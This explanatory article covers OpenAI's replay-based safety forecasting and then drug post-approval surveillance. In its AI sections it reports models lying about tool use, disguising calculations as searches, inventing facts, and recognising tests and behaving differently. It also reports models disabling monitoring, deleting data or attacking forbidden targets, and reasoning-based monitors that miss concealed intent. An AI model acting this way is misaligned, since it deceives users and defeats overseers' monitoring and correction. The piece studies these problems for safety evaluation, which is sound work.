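In June 2026 OpenAI described deployment simulation, a laboratory evaluation that it builds from field data. The company takes real conversations with a model already in use and has an unreleased model write the next reply, to learn how the new model would treat users before it is released. Another model then checks the replies for misconduct, so the result does not depend on users noticing a fault or objecting to it.

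### How a replay works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) divides the method into five steps. Suppose a user asked ChatGPT in January how much the fuel for a 1,400-kilometer drive would cost, and GPT-5.2 answered.

1. OpenAI picks this message at random from recent traffic. It keeps the conversation up to that point and deletes GPT-5.2's answer and everything after it.
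2. The candidate model, GPT-5.4, writes a new answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misconduct that OpenAI does not yet track.
4. For each kind it wants to track, OpenAI writes instructions for a grader, which is also a language model. The graders count how often each kind occurs, and OpenAI freezes these rates as forecasts.
5. After the release, the same graders read a sample of GPT-5.4's live conversations, and OpenAI compares the live rates with the forecasts.

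The last step is itself a form of field telemetry, and its accuracy depends on the graders. Many of the rates are around 10 per 100,000 replies. A grader that wrongly flagged one clean reply in 10,000 would add 10 per 100,000, doubling the measured rate. Because the grader would make the same mistake in the replay, the forecast and the live rate could agree while both were far too high.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

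Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of them came from the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others cover dishonesty, such as inventing a search result.

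OpenAI compared the replay with two simpler forecasts. One came from its existing safety tests, which cover only nine of the categories and use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2.

The team registered its forecasts on March 6, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in the figures for the simpler forecasts, and correcting them made the replay look worse by comparison.

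The replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three successive releases, the live rate of some type of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases where both methods produced a prediction. The replay was right in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in seven. However, three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the prompts, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the replay was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven, a difference that could easily be chance. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replay was right eight times and the prompts nine times.

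The forecast rates were also fairly close to the live ones. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a forecast made without any information about the new model would correlate well, because some behaviors are far more common than others. Invented facts were about 300 times as common as extremism with GPT-5.2 and about 70 times as common with GPT-5.4.

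Here are six of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misconduct | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Asking needless questions | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

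The replay was clearly successful in the first row. Lying about tools tripled, and a developer who trusted the replay would have known about the increase before the release. The fifth row is a serious miss, because the replay forecast a slight fall in emotional reliance and the rate rose by a factor of 2.5. Emotional reliance is close to what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025, although none of the 20 categories specifically covers flattery.

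Overall, the replay did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual result. If a forecast gives misconduct a probability p, and it occurs in K of N replies, the score is

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N,

and a lower score is better. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Its gain on lying about tools almost exactly canceled its loss on invented facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Against the difficult prompts it did better on average (p = 0.047), although the researchers do not treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected the figures after seeing the outcomes.

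OpenAI points out that the replay beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the replay because it covers only categories where a no-change forecast was bound to do poorly. Before a release, the developer does not know which categories those will be, only which changes the replay predicts. The replay's forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the live rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of them.

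Developers can get a better comparison by replaying the old model as well as the new one. In replay, the hate rate was 14.3 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4, while the live rates were 17.8 and 39.0. Both replay estimates were too low, but the errors partly canceled, and the replays correctly showed an increase. Williams and colleagues predicted directions by comparing the two models' replays, which helps explain why the predicted directions were more reliable than the predicted rates.

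### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. If a user asks how much a road trip will cost, the model might enter a multiplication into the browser tool and present this as research into fuel prices. The answer may be correct, so the user has little reason to complain.

The habit appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and OpenAI had no test for it. Williams and colleagues later found it with an automated audit when they replayed older conversations through GPT-5.1. A replay before the release would therefore have revealed it, even though the older conversations contained no examples for the model to copy. This is a single success with a common behavior, as the researchers knew of no other new kind of misconduct in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

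For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's live rate had been 11.0, so the replay predicted a decrease when the rate actually increased. Chance cannot explain the error. In about 200,000 conversations, the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, a rate of 1.7 corresponds to about three cases and a rate of 35.2 to about 70.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations. This splits the total error into two parts:

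live rate / forecast = (live rate / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / replay on old conversations).

The first fraction keeps the model and the mix of conversations the same, so any difference comes from the replay's environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. The second keeps the environment the same, so any difference comes from the conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the error on calculator hacking.

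The researchers suspect that the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since corrected this. Anthropic's evaluations missed the serving faults of 2025 partly for a similar reason. Future forecasts should have fewer large errors if the correction works, but the GPT-5.4 results do not show whether it does.

### Rates that change while the model stays the same

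Williams and colleagues also tracked misconduct week by week in the three earlier deployments. In the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was deployed than it changed from one model to the next. The difference between models exceeded the variation within one only in the categories with the largest changes.

Comparing the week before a release with the week after can mislead, because rates can change even when the model doesn't. Suppose harassment occurs in 40 replies per 100,000 in one week and 65 in another, with the same model. If the rate is 65 in the first week of a new model, the increase is not evidence that the new model is worse.

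OpenAI sometimes changes ChatGPT's standing instructions during a deployment, and the researchers could not separate the effect of these updates from the effect of changes in users or topics. Some of the variation must also be due to chance. Their sample for GPT-5.1 held about 200,000 conversations over four weeks, or 50,000 a week if they were spread evenly. Misconduct at a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about five times a week, with a standard error of about 2.2. Weekly counts of three and seven would both be normal, although the second is more than double the first.

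Replaying the same conversations through both models removes most of these problems. The topics, users and standing instructions are identical, so a difference larger than chance must come from the models or from how they interact with the replay's environment. In this respect, the replay resembles an A/B test without users. It cannot show how people would respond to the new model, because each replay ends after one reply. The researchers tried several turns and found no meaningful improvement. Simulated users, such as those built from the SWE-chat sessions, also address the lack of user responses.

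### Evaluation awareness

In most laboratory evaluations, the model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Field data doesn't have this weakness. If a model finds an unprotected password and leaves it alone, it may respect other people's property, or it may suspect a trap. The developer can learn much about real use from this good result only in the first case.

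Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using conversations generated by GPT-5.2. First, they asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test. Second, they searched the reasoning that the model writes before it answers for remarks about being in an alignment test. Third, they searched this reasoning for any thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor the model, which they call metagaming.

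| Measure | Real traffic | Replays | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector says "test" | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The detector relied largely on format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

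The 26.8% is an average over 15 very different tests. One test, about sabotaging safety evaluations, supplied more than half of the samples and had a rate of 44%, while in several others the model never mentioned being tested. Recognizing a test when asked also differs from thinking about it unprompted. The detector identified every SWE-bench programming task as a test, but the model's reasoning on those tasks never mentioned an alignment test.

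Replays aroused slightly less suspicion than real use. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens more often in real use than in replays without simulated tools.

### Simulated tools

Replays are much harder when the model acts as an agent. Suppose a programmer asked Codex in March to delete old backups. By May, the folders have changed, so a new model given the same request would not find the same files. OpenAI also cannot run an unreleased model on the live system, because it might delete the wrong files, which is the kind of harm the test is meant to predict.

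Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent enters a command, the simulator writes the response that the real system would probably have given. They tested it on about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI staff and gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services.

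A judge model was then given the real and simulated versions of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, where 50% is chance. The researchers had repeatedly improved both the simulator and the judge, but both used GPT-5.4, and a different judge might detect differences that this one missed. They also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and got rates of misconduct close to the real ones, which is better evidence that the forecasts are useful.

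### Suspicion in newer models

OpenAI repeated the exercise before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, replaying 54,218 internal Codex tasks through both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's. If the flags are independent, the standard error of the difference is about √(34 + 73), or 10, so the gap of 39 is unlikely to be due to chance.

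But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so the 0.76% figure is only a rough guide to how often Astra would show this awareness in real use. The judge picked the simulated session as the real one in 42.6% of pairs, so the simulations were still fairly realistic, though less so than in the earlier study.

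OpenAI then excluded every task on which either model had voiced suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Voiced suspicion therefore does not explain Astra's better result, though suspicion that a model did not voice still might. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 did not always put such awareness into words.

Traditional tests have the same problem to a greater degree. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found voiced awareness of being tested in 41% of its samples from Astra at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in those tests were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

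Anthropic also looks for signs inside the model that it is aware of being tested, using tools that interpret its internal activity. In 43% of the automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. The forum writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

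A model can also behave worse when it suspects that its situation is simulated. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people outside the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. They advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it believes nothing is real.

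### A public substitute for private conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, so OpenAI tested whether public conversations could be used instead. WildChat holds about a million chats from 2023 and 2024, from people who agreed to publication in exchange for free use of older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them through each of three GPT-5 models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

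*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that the replay also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the live rate. But errors were about 37 times larger across six categories involving tools and long tasks than in the other categories. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so they reveal little about how a model behaves three hours into a programming job.

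Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favored other OpenAI models, although the ranking barely changed with another OpenAI judge. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether the rankings agree because WildChat detects a general tendency toward serious misconduct or because both methods mostly measure common faults such as made-up facts.

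An outsider could look for regressions by sending the same WildChat prompts to a model every month and comparing the results. This would keep the mix of cases constant and might detect a change that the developer had not announced. With 100,000 prompts, a kind of misconduct must occur in about three of every 100,000 replies for the outsider to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. Establishing that its rate has changed requires many more examples.

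### Conversations and conduct that a replay cannot cover

OpenAI's main study used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. Because of privacy rules or technical limits, it excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise and API traffic, and conversations with attached files. If a new model started to invent figures when summarizing attached contracts, the replay would contain no example of it.

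Some of the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI counts a false statement as an invented fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was untrue. A model that stopped writing such thoughts down would therefore appear more honest even if its answers to users stayed the same. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the graders in the WildChat test, the average error for dishonest conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be chance. Sheahan and Carroll, who included more models, found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

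This affects the comparison between Astra and Sol because the monitor relied on the models' reasoning to judge misconduct, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating thoughts there. Suppose both models misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 73 of Sol's cases but only 34 of Astra's because Astra's reasoning contained less evidence. Flags would fall by 53% even though Astra behaved no better. The real effect is probably much smaller, since a monitor can recognize many destructive actions without reading any reasoning, and Astra also did better in tests that checked only its actions. In one of these tests, Sol attacked a forbidden server in 55% of attempts and Astra never did. A change in how openly the model reasons could matter more for the less serious flags, which include overstating success and fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%.

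Finally, replays miss rare failures. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. New kinds of misconduct must be more common than that to be found. After GPT-5.4's release, the audit of 700,000 live conversations found none, which suggests that no new kind occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000. This assumes that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times.

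A catastrophic failure could be far rarer. If it occurs once in ten million conversations, replaying one million gives only about a 10% chance of seeing it, and a 95% chance would require replaying 30 million. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, so if each had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 50 times a week.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimated failure rate for this selection. For example, if a failure occurs only in conversations about medication, and these make up 1% of traffic, replaying only those conversations would find it 100 times more often. The developer would have to guess the right subject in advance. This method would also miss failures that depend on a tool or ability the old model lacked, because the old conversations may contain no request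 that would trigger them.

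## How drug regulators detect harms after approval

OpenAI's replays are very unlikely to find a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Drug regulators have a similar problem with rare side effects, and since the 1960s they have built systems to find them after a drug goes on sale. The oldest source of evidence is the spontaneous report, an account of suspected harm that a patient, doctor or company decides to send in. A newer source is active surveillance, the planned, repeated analysis of health records covering a known population. Spontaneous reports resemble complaints about an AI product, and active surveillance resembles field telemetry.

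### Why trials miss harms

Trials before approval can miss a serious side effect if it is too rare to show up among the participants or affects only people whom the trial excluded, such as the frail (Kulldorff and Silva, 2017, *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*). Harm can also appear after the trial has ended.

A trial must give a drug to about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects one person in 10,000. One case proves little if the condition also occurs without the drug. For example, in trials of RotaShield, a vaccine against the stomach virus rotavirus, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. So did one of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. Even if the vaccine were harmless, at least five of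 the six cases would occur in the larger, vaccinated group by chance about 39% of the time.

The approval trials for rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, had the other two problems. They lasted three to six months and enrolled patients at low risk of heart disease. In a later trial, heart attacks, strokes and similar events became noticeably more common with rofecoxib than with a placebo only after 18 months, so a trial three times as long as the original ones could still have missed the difference.

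### Spontaneous reports and their faults

Modern drug surveillance grew out of the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before its makers withdrew it in the early 1960s. According to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark were the first countries to set up spontaneous reporting, and the World Health Organization (WHO) started an international program. The WHO's database, VigiBase, goes back to 1968 and held more than nine million reports by 2010.

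A reporting system is cheap, covers every drug on the market and can detect harms that nobody thought to look for. According to Laporte (2016), spontaneous reports have identified many side effects and shown how they develop, but they are ineffective for frequent, mild reactions and give no estimate of risk.

Most side effects never reach the reporting system. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had been reported. The median under-reporting rate was 94%. For studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

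Analysts could still follow changes in harm over time if doctors always reported the same share of cases, such as 6%, but publicity changes that share. If a news story prompts doctors to report 12% of cases, reports double while the harm stays the same. Bursts of complaints about products such as Claude Code have the same problem. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme example. VigiBase held 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib. About 93% of these heart attacks happened before Merck withdrew the drug, but people reported them only afterward. Patadia and colleagues suggest that doctors may have felt vindicated by the withdrawal, and that lawyers may have encouraged patients to come forward.

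One heart attack may also enter the database two or three times, because patients, doctors and manufacturers can all report it. And analysts don't know how many people took the drug, so they can't tell whether a thousand reports came from ten thousand users or ten million.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Analysts who don't know how many people take a drug can still check whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports on that drug than of the reports on other drugs. For example, heart attacks might appear in 6% of the reports on one drug (60 of 1,000) but only 1% of the reports on all other drugs (200 of 20,000).

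| | Reports of heart attacks | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | a = 60 | b = 940 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 19,800 |

The proportional reporting ratio is

[a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (60 / 1,000) / (200 / 20,000) = 6% / 1% = 6.

*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* lists a common set of thresholds: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The example easily meets all of them, with a chi-squared statistic of about 195 and an interval from 4.5 to 8.0.

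A result like this is a safety signal. *Practical applications of regulatory requirements for signal detection* quotes an international working group's definition, in which a signal suggests a possible causal link "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". The result gives regulators a reason to investigate, but it does not mean that the drug makes heart attacks six times as likely.

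The drug in the example could be harmless. Suppose it has 500,000 users, the other drugs have ten million, and one user in 1,000 in each group has a heart attack. That makes 500 heart attacks among the drug's users and 10,000 among the others. If doctors have read a worrying article about the drug, they might report 12% of the heart attacks in the first group and 2% of those in the second. The database then receives 60 reports and 200 reports, as in the table. The ratio is 6, although the true relative risk is 1.

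The ratio also depends on what else people report. If the drug attracts 5,000 additional reports of a mild rash, heart attacks make up only 60 of 6,000 reports, or 1%, and the ratio falls to 1, so screening could miss a real danger.

The ratio also depends on which drugs are used for comparison. If the drug treats arthritis, its users are mostly older and have more heart attacks than users of acne cream. If heart attacks make up 4% of reports on other arthritis drugs, the ratio within that group is only 1.5. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tests comparisons restricted to one area of medicine at a time. These comparisons remove some false signals, but they can also hide a harm that the whole class of drugs shares.

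Duplicates have a smaller effect here. If ten of the 60 heart attack reports are copies, removing them lowers the ratio from 6 to about 5. But with only three or four reports, a single copy could determine whether the drug passes the threshold.

### RotaShield, 1998 to 1999

Spontaneous reporting worked well for RotaShield, a vaccine the United States licensed on August 31, 1998. Cases of intussusception had occurred in the trials, so the package insert and the official recommendations mentioned it as a possible side effect. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which takes reports from doctors and parents, also had a search term for it.

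The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began investigating an oral rotavirus vaccine on May 27, 1999, after nine reported cases of intussusception in vaccinated infants (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001, *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*). By July 7, there were 15 reported cases (CDC, *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*). On July 16, seven weeks after the investigation began, CDC recommended that doctors stop using the vaccine until November. The manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew it in October.

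Fifteen reports were not proof. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* puts the normal rate of intussusception at 18 to 56 cases per 100,000 infants a year. The number of cases that should occur by coincidence in the week after a dose is therefore between

1,500,000 × (7/365) × 18/100,000 ≈ 5

and about 16 at the higher rate. So 15 cases in that week could have been coincidence if doctors had reported every case. If they had reported only 15%, the 15 reports would have represented 100 cases, far more than coincidence could explain. Nobody knew the reporting rate, so the reports alone could not settle the question.

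CDC settled the question by working with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and state health departments to look for cases themselves. A national case-control study found a higher risk of intussusception between 3 and 14 days after vaccination. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* estimates one or two extra cases for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. If the 1.5 million doses went to about 750,000 infants, that is 75 to 150 extra cases, many more than the 15 reported to VAERS by July.

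This harm was easy to report because intussusception is sudden, serious and uncommon, it came soon after the dose, and doctors had been warned about it. Infants lost little protection while vaccination was paused for the investigation, because the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country (CDC, 1999).

### Counting cases without waiting for reports

Heart attacks are much harder to detect this way. They are common among older people, so when a 70-year-old arthritis patient has one, the doctor may never suspect the painkiller. Active surveillance avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to suspect the drug.

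CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink does this for vaccines, using records from several health-care organizations. Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, describe its system for rapid monitoring, which works roughly as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, analysts choose an outcome and a risk window, such as bowel obstruction within 30 days of a dose.
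2. They use older records to estimate how often the outcome normally occurs in people of the same age and sex.
3. Each week, the health-care organizations send updated counts of vaccinations and outcomes.
4. Analysts multiply the number of vaccinated people by the normal rate to get an expected number of cases, then compare it with the actual number.
5. If the difference crosses a threshold, investigators check the records before they conclude that the vaccine is to blame.

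In 2008, the FDA created the Sentinel System, which covers drugs and other medical products. By 2016, its database included 178 million members of health insurance plans. The database is distributed, so insurers and other partners keep their own records, run the FDA's queries on them and send back the results.

Sentinel can study harms that even very large trials leave uncertain. After RotaShield, manufacturers tested two new rotavirus vaccines in trials of more than 60,000 infants. In the trial of one of them, RotaTeq, the relative risk of intussusception was 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6.4, according to a report from the Sentinel Initiative. The trial therefore could not rule out either a protective effect or a large increase in risk, and Sentinel then studied both vaccines in ordinary use.

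Active surveillance can be misleading when record-keeping changes. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial run of the Datalink's methods that compared two kinds of whooping cough vaccine. The older kind appeared to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, though earlier studies had suggested the opposite. Recorded seizures had been rising for years, probably because the health plans had become better at collecting data, and this made the later vaccine look worse. An AI company that adds a new way to detect retries could make the same mistake when it compares this year's model with last year's.

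### False alarms from repeated looks

Repeated weekly testing makes false alarms more likely. Suppose analysts test a harmless vaccine every week for a year at the 5% level. If each test used only new data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. In practice, each week's total includes all the earlier cases, so the results are correlated and the chance is closer to one in three, which is still far above 5%. AI trackers that run new tests each day are closer to the case where each test uses only new data. At the 5% level, a daily tracker of an unchanged model should raise about 18 false alarms a year.

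The Datalink controls this with the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It compares two explanations of the count so far. One is that the product has no effect. The other is that it multiplies the risk by whatever factor fits the data best, which is the observed number of cases, c, divided by the expected number, μ. The test uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods:

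LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c / μ).

If c is no larger than μ, analysts set the LLR to zero, because the test is designed to detect only increases. Before monitoring starts, they fix an upper limit on the expected number of cases and calculate a critical value that the LLR for a harmless product has only a 5% chance of ever crossing, no matter how often they check.

Suppose analysts plan to stop once the expected number reaches ten, and they require at least three cases before any alarm. Kulldorff and Silva's critical value for this design is 3.06. A few months in, the expected number is four and nine people have had the event:

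LLR = (4 − 9) + 9 × ln(9 / 4) ≈ 2.30.

This is too low for an alarm. With ten cases, the result is

LLR = (4 − 10) + 10 × ln(10 / 4) ≈ 3.16,

which is a signal. If the analysts had planned to look only once, at this point, nine cases would have been enough, since a harmless product would produce nine or more only about 2% of the time. The tenth case is the price of looking repeatedly.

This design has a 73% chance of detecting a product that doubles the risk. If monitoring continues until the expected number of cases is 20, the chance rises to 94%, and alarms that do occur come, on average, when the expected number is about 6.6. Kulldorff and Silva also found that requiring at least three cases before an alarm can improve both speed and power. Without that rule, a single very early case can set off the alarm, so the critical value has to be higher.

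The test accounts for chance, but it assumes the baseline is correct. If the analysts above had underestimated the normal rate, and the true expected number was five, ten cases would give an LLR of only 1.93 and no alarm. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* therefore combines MaxSPRT with a bias correction based on negative controls, which are outcomes the product cannot plausibly cause. For example, if broken toes also appear more common after a vaccine, something is wrong with the comparison. An A/A test, which compares two identical versions of an AI product, serves the same purpose.

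*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* describes another problem with these tests, which assume that old data stay the same. Health plans correct and complete their records after the first analysis, so a count that produced no alarm in March may have changed by June.

Active surveillance can take more than a year to detect a side effect. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) applied MaxSPRT to past records from nine US health plans. It detected four of five known side effects between 13 and 39 months after the start of monitoring, and raised no alarm for two drug-event pairs used as negative controls.

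### Rofecoxib, 1999 to 2004

The FDA approved rofecoxib on May 21, 1999. Merck withdrew it on September 30, 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it (Topol, *Failing the Public Health*). Evidence of the danger had appeared much earlier.

In June 2000 the FDA received the results of VIGOR, a trial that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. About 0.5% of those taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen. Many people concluded that naproxen protected the heart, but the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen lowered the risk or rofecoxib raised it. The journal article on VIGOR also left out three heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib, which made the difference look smaller.

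Naproxen alone could explain the result only if it prevented about four heart attacks out of five, but *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) combined 11 observational studies and found that it lowered the risk by about 14%. The paper also pooled the rofecoxib trials in order of date. By the end of 2000, they included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk with rofecoxib was 2.30 (95% interval 1.22 to 4.33). The risk showed little sign of depending on whether the comparison group took naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo. The paper concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

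The FDA added a warning to rofecoxib's label in April 2002. The decisive evidence came from the APPROVe trial, which compared rofecoxib with a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years with rofecoxib and 0.78 with the placebo, a relative risk of 1.92.

In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) used health records from the period to study how soon active surveillance would have revealed the risk. They identified 3,218 British users of rofecoxib who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. In a case-control comparison, they tested whether these patients were more likely to be taking the drug at the time than similar users who had stayed well. They also used a case-crossover comparison to test whether each patient was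 more likely to be taking it just before the event than in earlier periods.

| Evidence | Earliest clear sign of the risk | Relative risk at that time |
|---|---|---|
| European health records | July to September 2000 | 4.5 |
| Pooled trials | End of 2000 | 2.3 |
| British records, case-crossover | May 2001 | 3.9 |
| British records, case-control | May 2002 | 1.5 |
| Spontaneous reports in VigiBase | October to December 2004 | Cannot be estimated |

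Moslemzadeh and colleagues also cite a Danish study in which the delay was 1.5 years with one method and 3.5 years with another, so the choice of method matters about as much as having the records.

The earliest dates are probably too optimistic. The European figure comes from Patadia and colleagues, who used seven databases covering 30 million people. Their method did not correct for differences between people who took rofecoxib and people who didn't, and the estimate fell from 4.5 in 2000 to about 2 later, which suggests that bias or chance inflated the early figure. They also point out that delays in getting the data could have added six months to a year. The case-crossover method exaggerates the risk when prescriptions are rising, because a patient is then more likely to be taking the drug this month than last year, whether or not it causes heart attacks. Rofecoxib was new in 2001, so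 doctors were probably prescribing it increasingly often. With all five years of data, the case-crossover estimate was 1.83, while the case-control estimate was only 1.18.

All these researchers also knew which drug and which harm to examine. A real system would have to monitor many combinations of drugs and harms, and rofecoxib would have been on a long list of flagged drugs, some of them false alarms.

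The comparison may be unfair to VigiBase as well. Patadia and colleagues counted reports filed under "acute myocardial infarction" and two related terms, but left out plain "myocardial infarction", a separate term in the standard dictionary under which some earlier reports may have been filed. VigiBase's data from after the withdrawal are easier to interpret. A cautious version of the reporting ratio rose from 2.9 in late 2004 to 48 in 2006, when hardly anyone can still have been taking rofecoxib.

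*The Tell-Tale Heart* looked at hospital admissions without knowing which patients had taken rofecoxib. Admissions for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while rofecoxib was on sale, and had a correlation of 0.93 with national prescriptions of rofecoxib and a similar drug, celecoxib. Admissions for appendicitis and pneumonia did not follow the same pattern. This suggests that the drugs contributed to heart attacks, but another change in the same years, such as a more sensitive test for heart attacks, could have produced the same pattern.

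Health records would have been most useful for testing the idea that naproxen protected the heart. Graham, Campen and colleagues tested it in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), using Californian records from 1999 to 2001. They found 59% higher odds of serious heart disease with rofecoxib than with celecoxib, a comparison that did not involve naproxen. People taking naproxen had slightly higher odds than people who had stopped taking such painkillers, so naproxen did not appear to protect the heart. If regulators had seen these results in 2002, the reassuring reading of VIGOR would have been much harder to defend.

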